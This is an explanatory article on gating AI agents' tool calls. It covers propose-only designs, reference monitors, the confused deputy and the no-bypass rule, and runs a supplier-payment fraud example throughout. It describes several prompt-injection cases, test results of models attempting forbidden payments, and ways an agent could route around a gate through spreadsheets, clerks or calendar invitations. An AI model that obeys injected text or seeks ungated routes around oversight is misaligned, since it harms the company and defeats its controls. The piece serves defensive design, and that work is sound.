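# AI agents that propose but do not act, and the rule that no action may bypass the gate

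## How an AI agent acts, and what a gate is

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can request tools (a search engine, a database, a payment system) and read the results. Companies connect such agents to systems where a mistake costs money or exposes data. In a propose-only design, the agent can only submit proposals, which are structured requests with no effect of their own. A separate gate allows, refuses or refers each proposal, and a separate executor carries out the ones the gate allows. This design protects a bank account or a customer database only if the agent has no other way to reach it, a condition called the no-bypass rule.

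Most of the thinking behind the design comes from computer security in the 1970s and 1980s. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices and gives it three tools. One reads the mailbox that suppliers write to. Another looks up a supplier's name, address and bank account in the company's register. The third requests payment of an invoice and takes the supplier, the amount and the account number as arguments. One morning an email arrives in the name of the company's paper supplier, with an invoice for $8,400. It says the supplier has changed banks and asks for payment to a new account, but the register still holds the old one. Suppliers do change banks, but fraudsters were also sending emails like this to human bookkeepers long before AI agents existed.

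### From the model's text to a payment

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the loop in five steps. The steps below use the bookkeeping agent as the example.

1. The company's program sends the model its task and a list of the tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes.
2. The model returns text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the arguments: the lookup tool, say, and the name of the paper supplier. A field in the response marks that the model stopped in order to use a tool.
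3. The program reads this text, runs the lookup and puts the result into a standard form.
4. The program sends everything back to the model: the original messages, the model's own response and the register entry.
5. If the model names another tool, the program goes round again. If it returns a final answer, the loop ends.

The model only produces the text in step 2. Anthropic says "The model never runs anything on its own," and Claude receives a tool's description and result but never the code behind it. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange for the GPT models and refers to "actions suggested by the model" which the developer's code can then take. Between steps 2 and 3, the $8,400 payment is a short piece of text in the memory of an ordinary program. The program can run it, discard it or hold it until a person has looked at it. A gate is placed at this point, which exists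 however capable the model is.

Developers still have to put a check there. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* documents a ready-made loop that runs tools as soon as the model calls them, and directs developers who want human approval to write their own loop. If a company uses the ready-made loop and the payment tool's own code contains no check, the company pays as soon as the model calls the tool. Developers also have to check every call. A single response can contain several, and OpenAI advises developers to assume it does, so a program that inspects only the first call and runs the rest could make a payment without checking it.

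Anthropic runs the web search, web fetching and code execution tools on its own servers, and the work is usually complete before the customer's program receives anything. A customer therefore can't put a check on these tools in their own loop. The check has to run on Anthropic's side, or the customer has to leave the tool switched off.

### Credentials and sandboxes

A payment request is easier to check than a shell command, which can do many more things. The program in the loop receives one command, but that command can start other programs, and nothing those programs do goes back through step 2. Shells are among the standard tools for which Anthropic publishes definitions, along with file editors and browsers.

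The first is control over credentials. A credential is a key, token or password that lets its holder use a service. A bank's computers, for example, will accept a payment order from any program that presents the company's key. In the loop above, the payment tool's code holds the key, and the model doesn't need it. But if a copy is also stored in a settings file on the machine where an agent runs shell commands, the agent can read the file and send the bank an order directly, bypassing any check on the payment tool.

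The other device is the sandbox, an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can read, write or contact. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes an earlier form in hardware, a processor register that holds the start and length of the stretch of memory a program may use. The hardware checks every memory reference against those numbers. Since the check happens outside the program, the program's code cannot override the result. A sandbox for an agent applies the same idea to files and network addresses.

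### Why an agent would request the wrong payment

The simplest reason is that the agent makes a mistake. It reads the email, finds a different account in the register, and treats the newer information as correct, as a tired clerk could.

Text from outside can also steer the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes prompt injection to a developer's mistake. The developer puts instructions and untrusted material in a single prompt, then treats the answer as if the model had kept the two apart. In his example, a recruitment system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it. This is indirect injection, because the attacker never touches the AI system and only writes something it will later read. The supplier's email could contain such a line in white text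 on a white background.

Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Engineers fixed it with queries that keep commands and data in separate slots. David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model has no separate slots. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He says training and filters make attacks succeed less often but don't separate commands from data.

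Practitioners report much the same. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, an October 2026 report from a security conference in Monaco, specialists from five companies agreed that no model is infallible against injection. One described a firm whose agents read security logs for signs of attack. Web requests carry header fields that accept free text, and attackers used one to tell the agent to stop logging their address for ten minutes, which it did. The specialists' companies sell security products, and the firm in the log story isn't named, so the account deserves some caution. Even so, the evidence clearly points to models being vulnerable. More training isn't a dependable cure either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a case in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

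Third, the request may serve the agent's own aim. Training rewards some measurable result, and it can produce a model that pursues something its developers did not intend. A bookkeeping agent whose training rewarded closed invoices might enter whichever account number gets an invoice closed, and a worse one might have moving the money as its goal.

The request doesn't show which of these happened, because the text that arrives in step 2 is the same in each case: payment tool, paper supplier, $8,400, new account. This makes little difference for a gate, which can still compare the account number with the register and find that they differ.

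### The reference monitor

The US Air Force had a related problem in the early 1970s. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it had to assume that someone with a legitimate account, able to run his own programs, would try to reach other people's data. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel judged that commercial systems could not withstand such a user, because their designers had planned for accidents and dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic. An AI agent resembles this insider because it has legitimate access, produces requests that nobody wrote in advance, and may be following a stranger's instructions.

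The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, some data or a device against a list of what that program or its user may do. Anderson draws the list as a matrix, with users and programs down the side and the things they might use along the top. The bookkeeping agent's row would show that it may read supplier mail and the supplier register but has no access to the bank.

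Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs runs without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and is always invoked.

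He then compares the requirements with a real system, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which resembles a reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read from or write to a device, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, which broke the second requirement. Counting the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would break the third, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. It would also fail the requirement on tampering, because testers had repeatedly broken into it. A modern equivalent is an agent in a tight sandbox that can call a powerful tool outside it, where the tool does whatever the agent asks.

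Anderson demands that the gate be small partly out of a low opinion of break-in tests. If testers find a flaw, the owners can repair that flaw, but if they find none, the owners still don't know whether the system is secure.

Anderson acknowledges that his concept assumes the system can identify its users, nobody can get at the machine or the communication lines, and the hardware works. His matrix also records only kinds of access, such as whether a program may make payments, and a payment to a fraudster's account is the same kind of access as a payment to the paper supplier. A gate for agents must therefore meet Anderson's three requirements and also judge the contents of each request. That judgment tends to need a larger mechanism, and a language model is far too large to verify in the way he had in mind.

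### Complete mediation

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder turned experience of this kind into eight design principles. They call one of these, complete mediation, the primary underpinning of a protection system. It requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They conclude that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They are also skeptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If the company approves the paper supplier's account in March and withdraws approval in June, a program that still relies on the March approval will pay the supplier in July.

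Other principles on their list also appear in gates for agents. Fail-safe defaults means that access requires explicit permission, so anything the designers forgot stays closed. In a small example of this, OpenAI's sample code runs the functions named in it and raises an error for any other name the model produces. Least privilege gives each program only the authority its job requires. Separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different parties, so that no single accident or deception can open the lock. Splitting a payment between an agent that requests it and a gate that decides is an example, provided that the same email can't deceive both.

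Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why gaps remain. Normal use doesn't include attempts to get in by improper paths, so an unwanted path causes no visible trouble. A company could pay every invoice correctly for a year while a second route to its bank stood open. Because the goal is to prevent all unauthorized use, proving a system secure would require anticipating every threat. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore offer their principles as warnings about where a designer should look again.

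### The confused deputy

A system can check every access and still do the wrong thing. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so the staff had given it permission to write in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

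The access check correctly confirmed that the compiler could write in this directory, which was all it was built to check. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission to write the statistics and the user's permission to write the output, with no way to indicate which one it was using. He rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in SYSX, but some users have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory holds other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare tried a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

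Hardy's remedy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object. The ticket both identifies the file and authorizes its use. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a ticket for the output file. The user can't do the same for the billing file without having a ticket for it. Hardy worked for a firm that built an operating system on this principle, and he advocated for it, but his diagnosis doesn't depend on the product.

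The bookkeeping agent is in the compiler's position. It has the company's authority to request payments, and a stranger's email supplies the account number. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* quotes a researcher at the vendor Ox Security on current attacks: "The agent already has the permissions it needs." Ox examined agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions, and found prompt injection or poisoned tools in 26% of those it flagged as suspicious. None of the flagged skills relied on code that runs at installation. These figures cover only flagged skills, so they don't give a rate for all skills, but they suggest that attackers who use skills find it enough to persuade the agent.

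David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that engineers could repair Hardy's compiler but have nowhere in a model to apply such a repair, so they should focus on fixed, non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do. Part of Hardy's remedy can still be applied to the tools. For reliability, OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. A refund tool, for example, can take the order number from the program. A payment tool built this way would accept an invoice number and fetch the account from the register, so the model could not enter the new account number from the email. The company would still have to deal with suppliers who really have changed banks, and whoever can edit the register would decide where the money goes.

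David C also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. No company lets strangers who send it email operate its payment system, so an agent that reads strangers' email shouldn't operate it either. The bookkeeping agent, whose job is to read such email and get invoices paid, can still request payment under this rule, because a stranger is also free to send the company an invoice and ask for money.

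## What it means for an agent only to propose

An agent only proposes when its output is a request to another program and it cannot cause the requested effect without that program. The bookkeeping agent meets this test if it has no bank key and the program that has one pays only the requests that pass the company's check.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026) defines this arrangement exactly. The definition was written with scientific research assistants in mind, but it applies unchanged to payments.

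### Propose, decide, execute

The definition starts from a finite list of action types. Each type has typed parameters, so the list also fixes what sort of value goes in each place. A payment might take a supplier number, an amount in euros and an account number. The policy is then a function, σ:

σ : action type × parameters × context → {allow, deny}

The context is what the checking program knows independently of the request, such as the user's identity, the permissions of the session and any labels that mark data as confidential or untrusted. Each action has three phases:

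1. Propose: the model picks an action type from the list and fills in the parameters.
2. Decide: a program that contains no language model computes σ.
3. Execute: if the answer is allow, a piece of trusted code called an adapter turns the request into a real call to the bank or the mail server. The model never writes that call.

Because the list of action types is finite, the company needs far fewer rules. If no action type deletes a supplier record, for example, the model cannot propose deleting one, so no rule against it is needed. Because σ is deterministic, it always returns the same answer for the same request in the same context, and the company can test its rules before the agent runs. A persuasive email may change what the agent proposes, but it can't change the rule used to check the proposal.

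Bhattarai and Vu state the guarantee as a theorem. If σ is correct and deterministic, contains no language model and mediates every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is missing from the list or one that σ denies. This follows almost directly from the conditions, since a refused action can't run if every action has to pass a correct check. The theorem is more useful for identifying what engineers have to make true, and the hardest condition to meet is that σ mediates every action. The theorem covers only authorization, so an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

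Bhattarai and Vu's worked example is a research assistant with six action types: retrieve, read a document, summarize, write to memory, send an email and declassify. An attacker hides an instruction in a PDF to email out a private login key. The agent may well propose that email. The gate blocks it because the key came from data labelled confidential and no declassification came before the email. But the agent can also propose declassification. Bhattarai and Vu require a record of each declassification, but a record alone wouldn't stop an agent that proposes the declassification first and the email second, so the rule for declassifying has to depend on something the agent doesn't control.

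They also split the agent in two. A planner reads the untrusted documents and may propose actions, while a worker with higher privileges carries out the allowed ones and receives only labelled summaries or extracted fields. In bookkeeping, the planner would read the supplier's email and the worker would receive an invoice number, an amount and an account.

Critics object that a finite list is too restrictive for real work. Bhattarai and Vu answer that a deployer can extend it to any legitimate use, as long as it never includes unbounded, free-form execution. Without that exception, a finite list could contain the single entry "run this shell command" and so permit almost any command. The definition therefore suits jobs whose consequential actions someone can list in advance, such as refunds, payments and changes to records. It suits coding agents much less well, because they have to run programs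 they have just written. Bhattarai and Vu propose that a good gate should wrongly block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and reduce task success by less than 10%, but they report no measurements against either target.

*Agentao* (2026), a runtime for tool-using agents, makes the same separation. The model may propose an action, and the runtime determines whether it runs and under what constraints. Every proposal carries an identifier, the tool's name, the arguments, the capability it would use and some metadata for the permission check. The identifier lets an investigator later match a permission decision to the tool's output.

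### One form for equivalent requests

A rule can fail because the same action can be expressed in several ways. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives three requests to put a payments service into live use. The first is the English sentence "Deploy the payments service to production." The second calls a tool named "deploy" with the environment "prod", and the third uses the action "release" with the environment "production". A rule that refuses "deploy" to "prod" would miss the third request.

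Faramesh, a control layer between agents and the systems they act on, therefore rewrites every proposal into a canonical form before deciding on it. The form includes who is acting, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, how far the consequences could spread and the surrounding context, but not the agent's explanation for the action. All three deployment requests become the operation "deploy" on the resource "payments", with the environment set to production. Faramesh then computes a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. The hash can later be used to check that the action that runs is the one that was approved.

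The decision function takes the canonical form, the policy and the current state of the system, and returns permit, defer or deny. Defer holds the action until a person approves it. An action may run only if the function returns permit, so a timeout or a missing policy cannot let it through.

Fatmi traces the procedure for three versions of one email request, which differ in field order, a stray space after the message and an extra empty field. All three reduce to the same bytes. On one workstation, the prototype took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to rewrite a request, decide on it and record the decision, and 95% of decisions took under 10 milliseconds. A language model usually takes seconds to respond, so speed is a weak objection to a gate made of fixed rules.

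Those email versions are the easy case because they differ only in spelling and layout. Software can match "release" to "deploy" only if someone has defined them as equivalent. The English sentence is harder still, because turning free text into an operation requires interpretation. Fatmi requires all proposals with the same effect to reduce to one form, but also puts semantic interpretation outside the scope of the work. These two positions conflict for free text. The conflict is much smaller if the agent has to choose from a finite list, as in Bhattarai and Vu's definition, because the model has then already named the operation in the gate's vocabulary.

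An agent can get a refused action through under another name if the rewriting step treats too few requests as equivalent. But if the step treats too many as equivalent, the gate can't tell different actions apart. For example, dropping a trailing space is harmless in an email but could be a serious mistake in a password.

Recent designs also base their rules on effects, so that each tool doesn't need its own rules. Different tools can do the same thing under different names and argument formats, so *SecureGARD* (2026) converts each call into a class of action with its effects, the roles of its parameters and its context. The gate in *KAIJU* (2026) classifies effects more crudely, scoring reading 0, writing 1 and deleting 2. A tool's score can vary with its arguments, so a database tool gets different scores for a lookup and a deletion. Whoever or whatever starts the task sets the maximum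 score allowed, and the model has no influence over it.

### Instructions, short menus and permission prompts

Several common safeguards look like a propose-only design but work differently. The simplest is an instruction in the model's prompt, such as "Always ask a person before paying." If the company added only this instruction, the program would still pay whenever the model called the payment tool. No matter how often the model follows the instruction, whether a person is asked still depends on the model, which the supplier's email can influence.

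Bhattarai and Vu claim to prove David C's point that training doesn't separate commands from data. They argue that if a model tells the two apart by content alone, some attacker's text will have a nonzero probability of passing as a command. The proof is only a sketch, and it largely assumes that anything learned from content can be forged. The long record of successful injections is better evidence. The practical conclusion holds even without the theorem, because an instruction to the model leaves the bank key with the program that obeys it.

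Companies also restrict which tools an agent can see. This helps, because an agent with no payment tool can't pay through one. But the bookkeeping agent needs that tool, and a list of allowed tools, like Anderson's matrix, doesn't distinguish one payment from another. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls the restriction of tools capability gating and contrasts it with per-call authorization, which decides whether a particular call, with its particular values, may run. Checking the types of the arguments isn't enough, since a fraudster's account number has the same format as anyone else's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues for authorizing each tool call. By the time the call arrives, planning steps, retrieved documents and other agents may stand between it and the user's request. The credential used for the call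 doesn't establish whose authority it exercises or for what task.

The permission prompt is the easiest to confuse with a gate, because a person sees a proposed action and clicks yes or no. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user, and manual approval is the most common way to manage the risk. But the prompt interrupts one path in a program that can already act, and anything an approved command starts runs without another prompt.

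One difference between a propose-only design and a program with a permission prompt is what happens when someone switches off the checking component. In a propose-only design, the payments stop because nothing else will carry the agent's requests to the bank. With a permission prompt, the program keeps making payments without asking anyone. A company can turn such a program into a propose-only design by moving the credentials to a separate executor that acts only on approved requests, though the person clicking yes or no might not notice the change.

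### What three agent frameworks check

Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher in Chile, examined the public source code of three products that developers use to build agents. He wanted to know whether anything checks the arguments the model fills in against a policy before a tool runs, and refuses the call if the check fails. By default, all three products restrict the tools, but none authorizes the arguments of each call.

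LangChain and its companion LangGraph are general frameworks for building agents. When an agent requests a tool, their code looks it up by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right shape, and then runs it. Developers can attach functions that observe a call, but the values those functions return do not block it. Developers can also add a human approval step, which is not included by default.

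LlamaIndex, another general framework, checks that the named tool exists, then passes the model's arguments to it. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns a "not found" result to the model and raises no security alert.

The Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe, so mistakes are more serious. It offers a fixed list of permitted actions and an API key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, currency, customer and other values the model supplied. Stripe may run further checks on its own servers, but Mellafe Zuvic did not examine them.

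He describes these findings as documented design choices and doesn't claim a formal vulnerability in any of the products. Each product leaves the developer to add the missing check, much as the ready-made loop in Anthropic's developer kit does. But a developer who assumes that giving an agent a short list of tools is the same as authorizing its actions will ship the agent without an authorization check.

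To show the consequence, he built a LangChain agent around an imitation merchant account and gave it a prewritten model output requesting that payouts be redirected to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal path made the change, and a companion test with LlamaIndex showed the same gap. Because the output was prewritten, the test shows how the framework handles a bad request but not how often a model makes one.

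A separate experiment tested whether 27 models would attempt a forbidden action when an attacker's text presented it as necessary for the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the sort a company might choose for high volumes of work, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, against 19% for fifteen flagship models. GPT-4o mini attempted it in every trial and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none. In a paired comparison, GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of trials when the attacker asked crudely and in all of them when the request seemed to serve the task. In a Spanish-language test of Latam-GPT, the same change in framing lowered the rate from 24% to 4%. The attempts took place in a sandbox, on scenarios that one author wrote, so the averages may not carry over to other attacks. They do show that a developer can't rely on the model to avoid a forbidden action when the check that would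 block it is missing.

### ScopeGate and an invoice for 4,800 euros

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote ScopeGate, a small program that supplies the check. It contains no language model and applies its rules in a fixed order:

1. Scope. The tool must appear in the policy, so a misspelled or newly discovered tool gets a refusal.
2. Authorization. Where the policy limits an argument to certain values, the value must be on the list.
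3. Money ceiling. For payments and refunds, the amount must be an ordinary finite number between zero and a set maximum.
4. Idempotency. Where the policy demands it, the surrounding program must supply a key that identifies the operation, so that a repeated request doesn't pay twice. The model can't supply this key.
5. Default deny. A call runs only if it has passed everything above, and any error along the way counts as a refusal.

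Suppose the bookkeeping agent now receives an invoice for 4,800 euros, again in the paper supplier's name and with a new account number. The company's ceiling is 5,000 euros. The request passes the scope check because the payment tool is in the policy, but it fails authorization because the new account isn't in the register. ScopeGate stops there, without checking the amount against the ceiling. If the company had set only a ceiling, the fraudster would have received the 4,800 euros.

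The table follows this request and three variations through the checks, assuming that the surrounding program supplies a valid key each time.

| Request | Scope | Account on list | At most 5,000 euros | Key | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 euros to the new account | pass | fail | – | – | refuse |
| 4,800 euros to the paper supplier's registered account | pass | pass | pass | pass | allow |
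| 5,200 euros to the paper supplier's registered account | pass | pass | fail | – | refuse |
| The paper supplier's 4,800 euros to the cleaning firm's registered account | pass | pass | pass | pass | allow |

The last row shows a mistake that the published algorithm would let through. It checks each argument against its own list but doesn't check whether the account belongs to the supplier. A dishonest cleaning firm that already had an account in the register could exploit this. The company could fix it by having the payment program fetch the account from the supplier's entry, or by adding a rule about the pair. The algorithm also checks each call separately, so two invoices for 4,800 euros, each with its own key, would both pass, paying out 9,600 euros. A false invoice for paper that never arrived would also pass if it named the registered account.

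If the paper supplier really has changed banks, the same rule blocks a legitimate payment until someone other than the agent updates the register. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed for the whole conversation. Otherwise the email that corrupts the request could also corrupt the register. A bookkeeper would have to phone the supplier on a known number and enter the new account by hand.

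Progent, an earlier system that also checks tool names and arguments by fixed rules, lets its policy change more freely. According to *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), Progent accepts a policy change automatically if a solver shows that it only narrows what the agent may do, and asks for separate approval if it would widen it. Narrowing the policy cannot open a new way to pay a fraudster, though a bad update could still block honest suppliers.

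Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed inputs designed to slip past it. They included look-alike letters, invisible characters, values of the wrong type, altered tool names and strange amounts of money. The current version allowed none of them.

An earlier version of the gate had let through a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), a special numeric value that results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Any test of whether NaN is greater than another number comes out false. The old code effectively refused a payment if the amount was greater than the ceiling of 5,000, so the NaN payment passed. The corrected code requires the amount to be finite and between zero and the ceiling, which excludes NaN. The bug occurred in a short program written specifically to refuse bad requests, and it's a good argument for writing checks that state what is acceptable.

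In an adaptive test, the language model GLM-5.2 played the attacker over 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason after each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate refused all of them. Of the other rounds, nine produced malformed requests and two produced harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In a test closer to the bookkeeping case, a payment assistant received a message that looked like a routine update of bank details. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air each requested the unauthorized payment in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every request. In a control test, it allowed all ten legitimate requests.

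This is a small test, run by the person who wrote the program, with imitation payments. Ten legitimate requests are too few to give a good estimate of the false denial rate. A gate that wrongly refused one payment in ten would still approve ten in a row about a third of the time. The zeros in the attack results need to be interpreted differently, because a program that looks up an account on a list doesn't fail at random. It fails on kinds of input that its author didn't anticipate, such as NaN, and more rounds against the same attacker might never find another. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges this and lists outside testing, longer attacks and attempts to poison the policy as future work. The results also apply only to calls that pass through ScopeGate.

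### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub, where programmers store and review code, runs a propose-only design on a much larger scale. Its Agentic Workflows let developers describe a task in plain English, such as sorting bug reports or writing tests, and have a coding agent do it inside GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated jobs on a repository. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub announced general availability on 28 October 2026. GitHub offers the tool on free and paid plans.

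The agent's job has permission to read from GitHub but not to write to it. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the designers set this limit because they assume an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse legitimate channels. When the agent wants to open an issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or task), it calls a tool that checks the format of the request and adds a line to a file. The tool then returns "success", which means only that it has recorded the request, not that anything has changed on GitHub yet.

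Once the agent has finished, the system passes the file to a separate job, in which another AI model looks for leaked secrets and malicious code and returns pass or fail. GitHub's *Security Architecture* specifies that this detector uses the same AI engine as the workflow, with a different prompt, so text that misled the agent might mislead the detector too. If the file passes, other jobs with write permission process it. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, these jobs check the format again, enforce limits on the number of requests, clean the text, filter links, verify the target repository and resolve references to other items, in that order. They call GitHub's interface only if every step succeeds.

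Suppose a stranger opens an issue with hidden text that tells the agent to post an advertising link under every open issue. The agent obeys and requests forty comments. The default limit is one comment per run, so the job rejects the batch. If the agent had requested a single comment, the default settings would have attached it to the issue that started the run, even if the agent named another. If the workflow's author had set a list of allowed domains that didn't include the link's, the job would also have removed the link. The gate would then have changed the proposal and carried out the changed version, rather than only allowing or refusing it.

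The design also avoids the mistake in Hardy's compiler, which used its own authority to open a file that a user had named. An agent can ask to attach a file to an issue by giving the file's location. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the part of the system without write permission reads the file and puts its contents into the request. The job with write permission receives only the contents and never opens a location that the agent chose.

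A workflow can do all this without anyone looking at the result. GitHub states that configured outputs may automatically publish content, update metadata or merge pull requests (proposed code changes) into the project, and that review depends on the configuration. The merge output is experimental, has a default limit of one and waits until the repository's own policy checks have passed, but those checks need not include a human reviewer. According to the specification, manual approval is a bottleneck that defeats the purpose of automation, but an agent may still produce content that looks legitimate and stays within the limits yet is wrong for the situation.

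The person who writes the workflow can also undo the separation. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. If that person gives the agent's own job write permission, the agent can change the repository directly, and the checks apply only to the requests it still submits.

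## What the no-bypass rule says and why it covers every route

The no-bypass rule requires every route from any agent to a protected effect to pass through the gate. A route is any chain of causes by which an agent's output can produce the effect. The rule therefore excludes a GitHub workflow whose agent has its own write permission.

### The route graph

To apply the rule, draw a graph. Its nodes are the agents, tools, files, programs and people in the system, plus the effects the company wants to protect. An arrow runs from one node to another wherever the first can cause a change in the second. Then delete the gate, along with every arrow into or out of it. The rule holds if no path remains from any agent to any protected effect. If G is the graph and g is the gate:

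for every agent a and every protected effect e, G − g contains no path from a to e.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent gets two more tools. The company keeps a spreadsheet of expenses, and a job that runs every night pays whatever the spreadsheet lists. The agent can edit the spreadsheet because someone wanted it to fill in missing receipts. It can also email a clerk who has her own login at the bank. The graph now has three paths to a payment:

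- agent → gate → executor → payment
- agent → spreadsheet → nightly job → payment
- agent → clerk → payment

Deleting the gate removes the first path but leaves the other two, so the system breaks the rule even if the gate has refused every bad request it ever received. If the fraudster's email steers the agent, the agent can enter $8,400 and the new account number in the spreadsheet, and the nightly job will pay without anyone having to break into anything.

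The company can close the spreadsheet route by removing the agent's permission to edit the spreadsheet, or by making the nightly job submit its payments to the gate. The route through the clerk is harder to close because she has to read email to do her job. But the company can send her payments through the same check of account numbers, so that deleting the gate would also cut the path through her.

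*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) counts the model, the code that drives it and any process they start as one agent, so a script that the bookkeeping agent writes and launches belongs to that agent's node. If the company's travel agent can pay any account and the bookkeeping agent can send it messages, the bookkeeping agent has a fourth path. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues for a check that sits outside the agent and applies uniformly to all agents in an organization.

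The gate has to cover every tool that can produce a restricted effect, whatever the tool is called. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a company that requires approval before an agent emails an outsider. The agent adds the outsider to a meeting instead, and the calendar sends them an invitation with the meeting's details. The proposed remedy is to require approval for using the ability to send information outside the company, which both tools need. This works only if whoever labels the tools notices that the calendar sends messages.

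A system can pass the deletion test and still pay the fraudster. Suppose the company puts spreadsheet edits behind the gate, which treats them as ordinary file edits. Every path now goes through the gate, but the gate approves the edit as a file change without checking the payment it causes. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that excludes this case. It requires every available path with an effect equivalent to a protected action *a* to be either blocked or authorized as *a*. To allow the edit, the gate would have to authorize it as a payment, which is difficult when the payment happens hours later.

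The test also passes if the agent can edit the supplier register that the gate consults. The payment still goes through the gate, but the gate compares the fraudster's account with an entry the agent has just changed. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof covers this case, so a company needs to meet both that requirement and the no-bypass rule.

### Why one open route is enough

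The argument for covering every route has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can rely on the agent's output being safe.
2. A gate stops only what reaches it.
3. An agent that someone has steered, or that pursues a goal of its own, can choose its route.
4. So one open route can undo the protection on all the others.

Better models weaken the first premise somewhat. In Mellafe Zuvic's trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted the forbidden action. But those trials covered a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker can keep writing new ones. As Bhattarai and Vu point out, alignment doesn't let a model verify who wrote a text, so an honest agent could still believe the email about the supplier's new bank. The premise therefore doesn't require a malicious agent, though it does depend on the stakes. A company can reasonably trust an agent to file receipts if a misfiled receipt is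 the worst outcome. The rule allows for this by covering only the effects that someone has chosen to protect.

The second premise is almost true by definition, though designers can forget it once they have built a good gate. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) makes no security claim for any route that a deployment leaves outside its gate. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) likewise says that placing the check outside the model is necessary but not enough, because the check must also cover every path. Other safeguards may still catch what the gate misses, as when the bank flags the payment or the clerk phones the supplier. These reduce the expected loss, but the company can't rely on them as it can on a rule it has written and tested.

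A check can also come after the agent's work. In SpecHarness, the system Li and colleagues built to hold agents to written requirements, agents do some work in isolation and the system checks the result before accepting it. For a report or a piece of code, this can protect as well as a check in advance, because nothing outside has changed yet. It wouldn't work for a payment the bank has already sent.

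The argument rests mostly on the third premise. Suppose there are 20 routes to a payment and 19 pass through the gate. If the agent only makes mistakes, and they are spread evenly across the routes, 5% of them bypass the gate. If the agent deliberately uses the twentieth route, every attempt bypasses it. More generally, let qᵢ be the probability that a harmful attempt takes route i. The probability of bypassing the gate is the sum of qᵢ over the ungated routes, and an agent that chooses its route deliberately can make that sum 1 if even one route is ungated.

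To bypass the gate, the agent has to find another route. A stranger who writes an email probably knows nothing about the company's expenses spreadsheet, but the agent has a description of every tool it can use and chooses among them. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, identify a central difficulty in this, which is that the user states a goal but the agent selects the operations and revises its plan as results arrive. An agent told to get invoices paid could meet a refusal from the payment tool and turn to the spreadsheet without any bad intent. Similarly, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that agents that can write code could in principle use it to get around their own guardrails. The premise requires only that agents can look for another route, and none of this measures how often they do.

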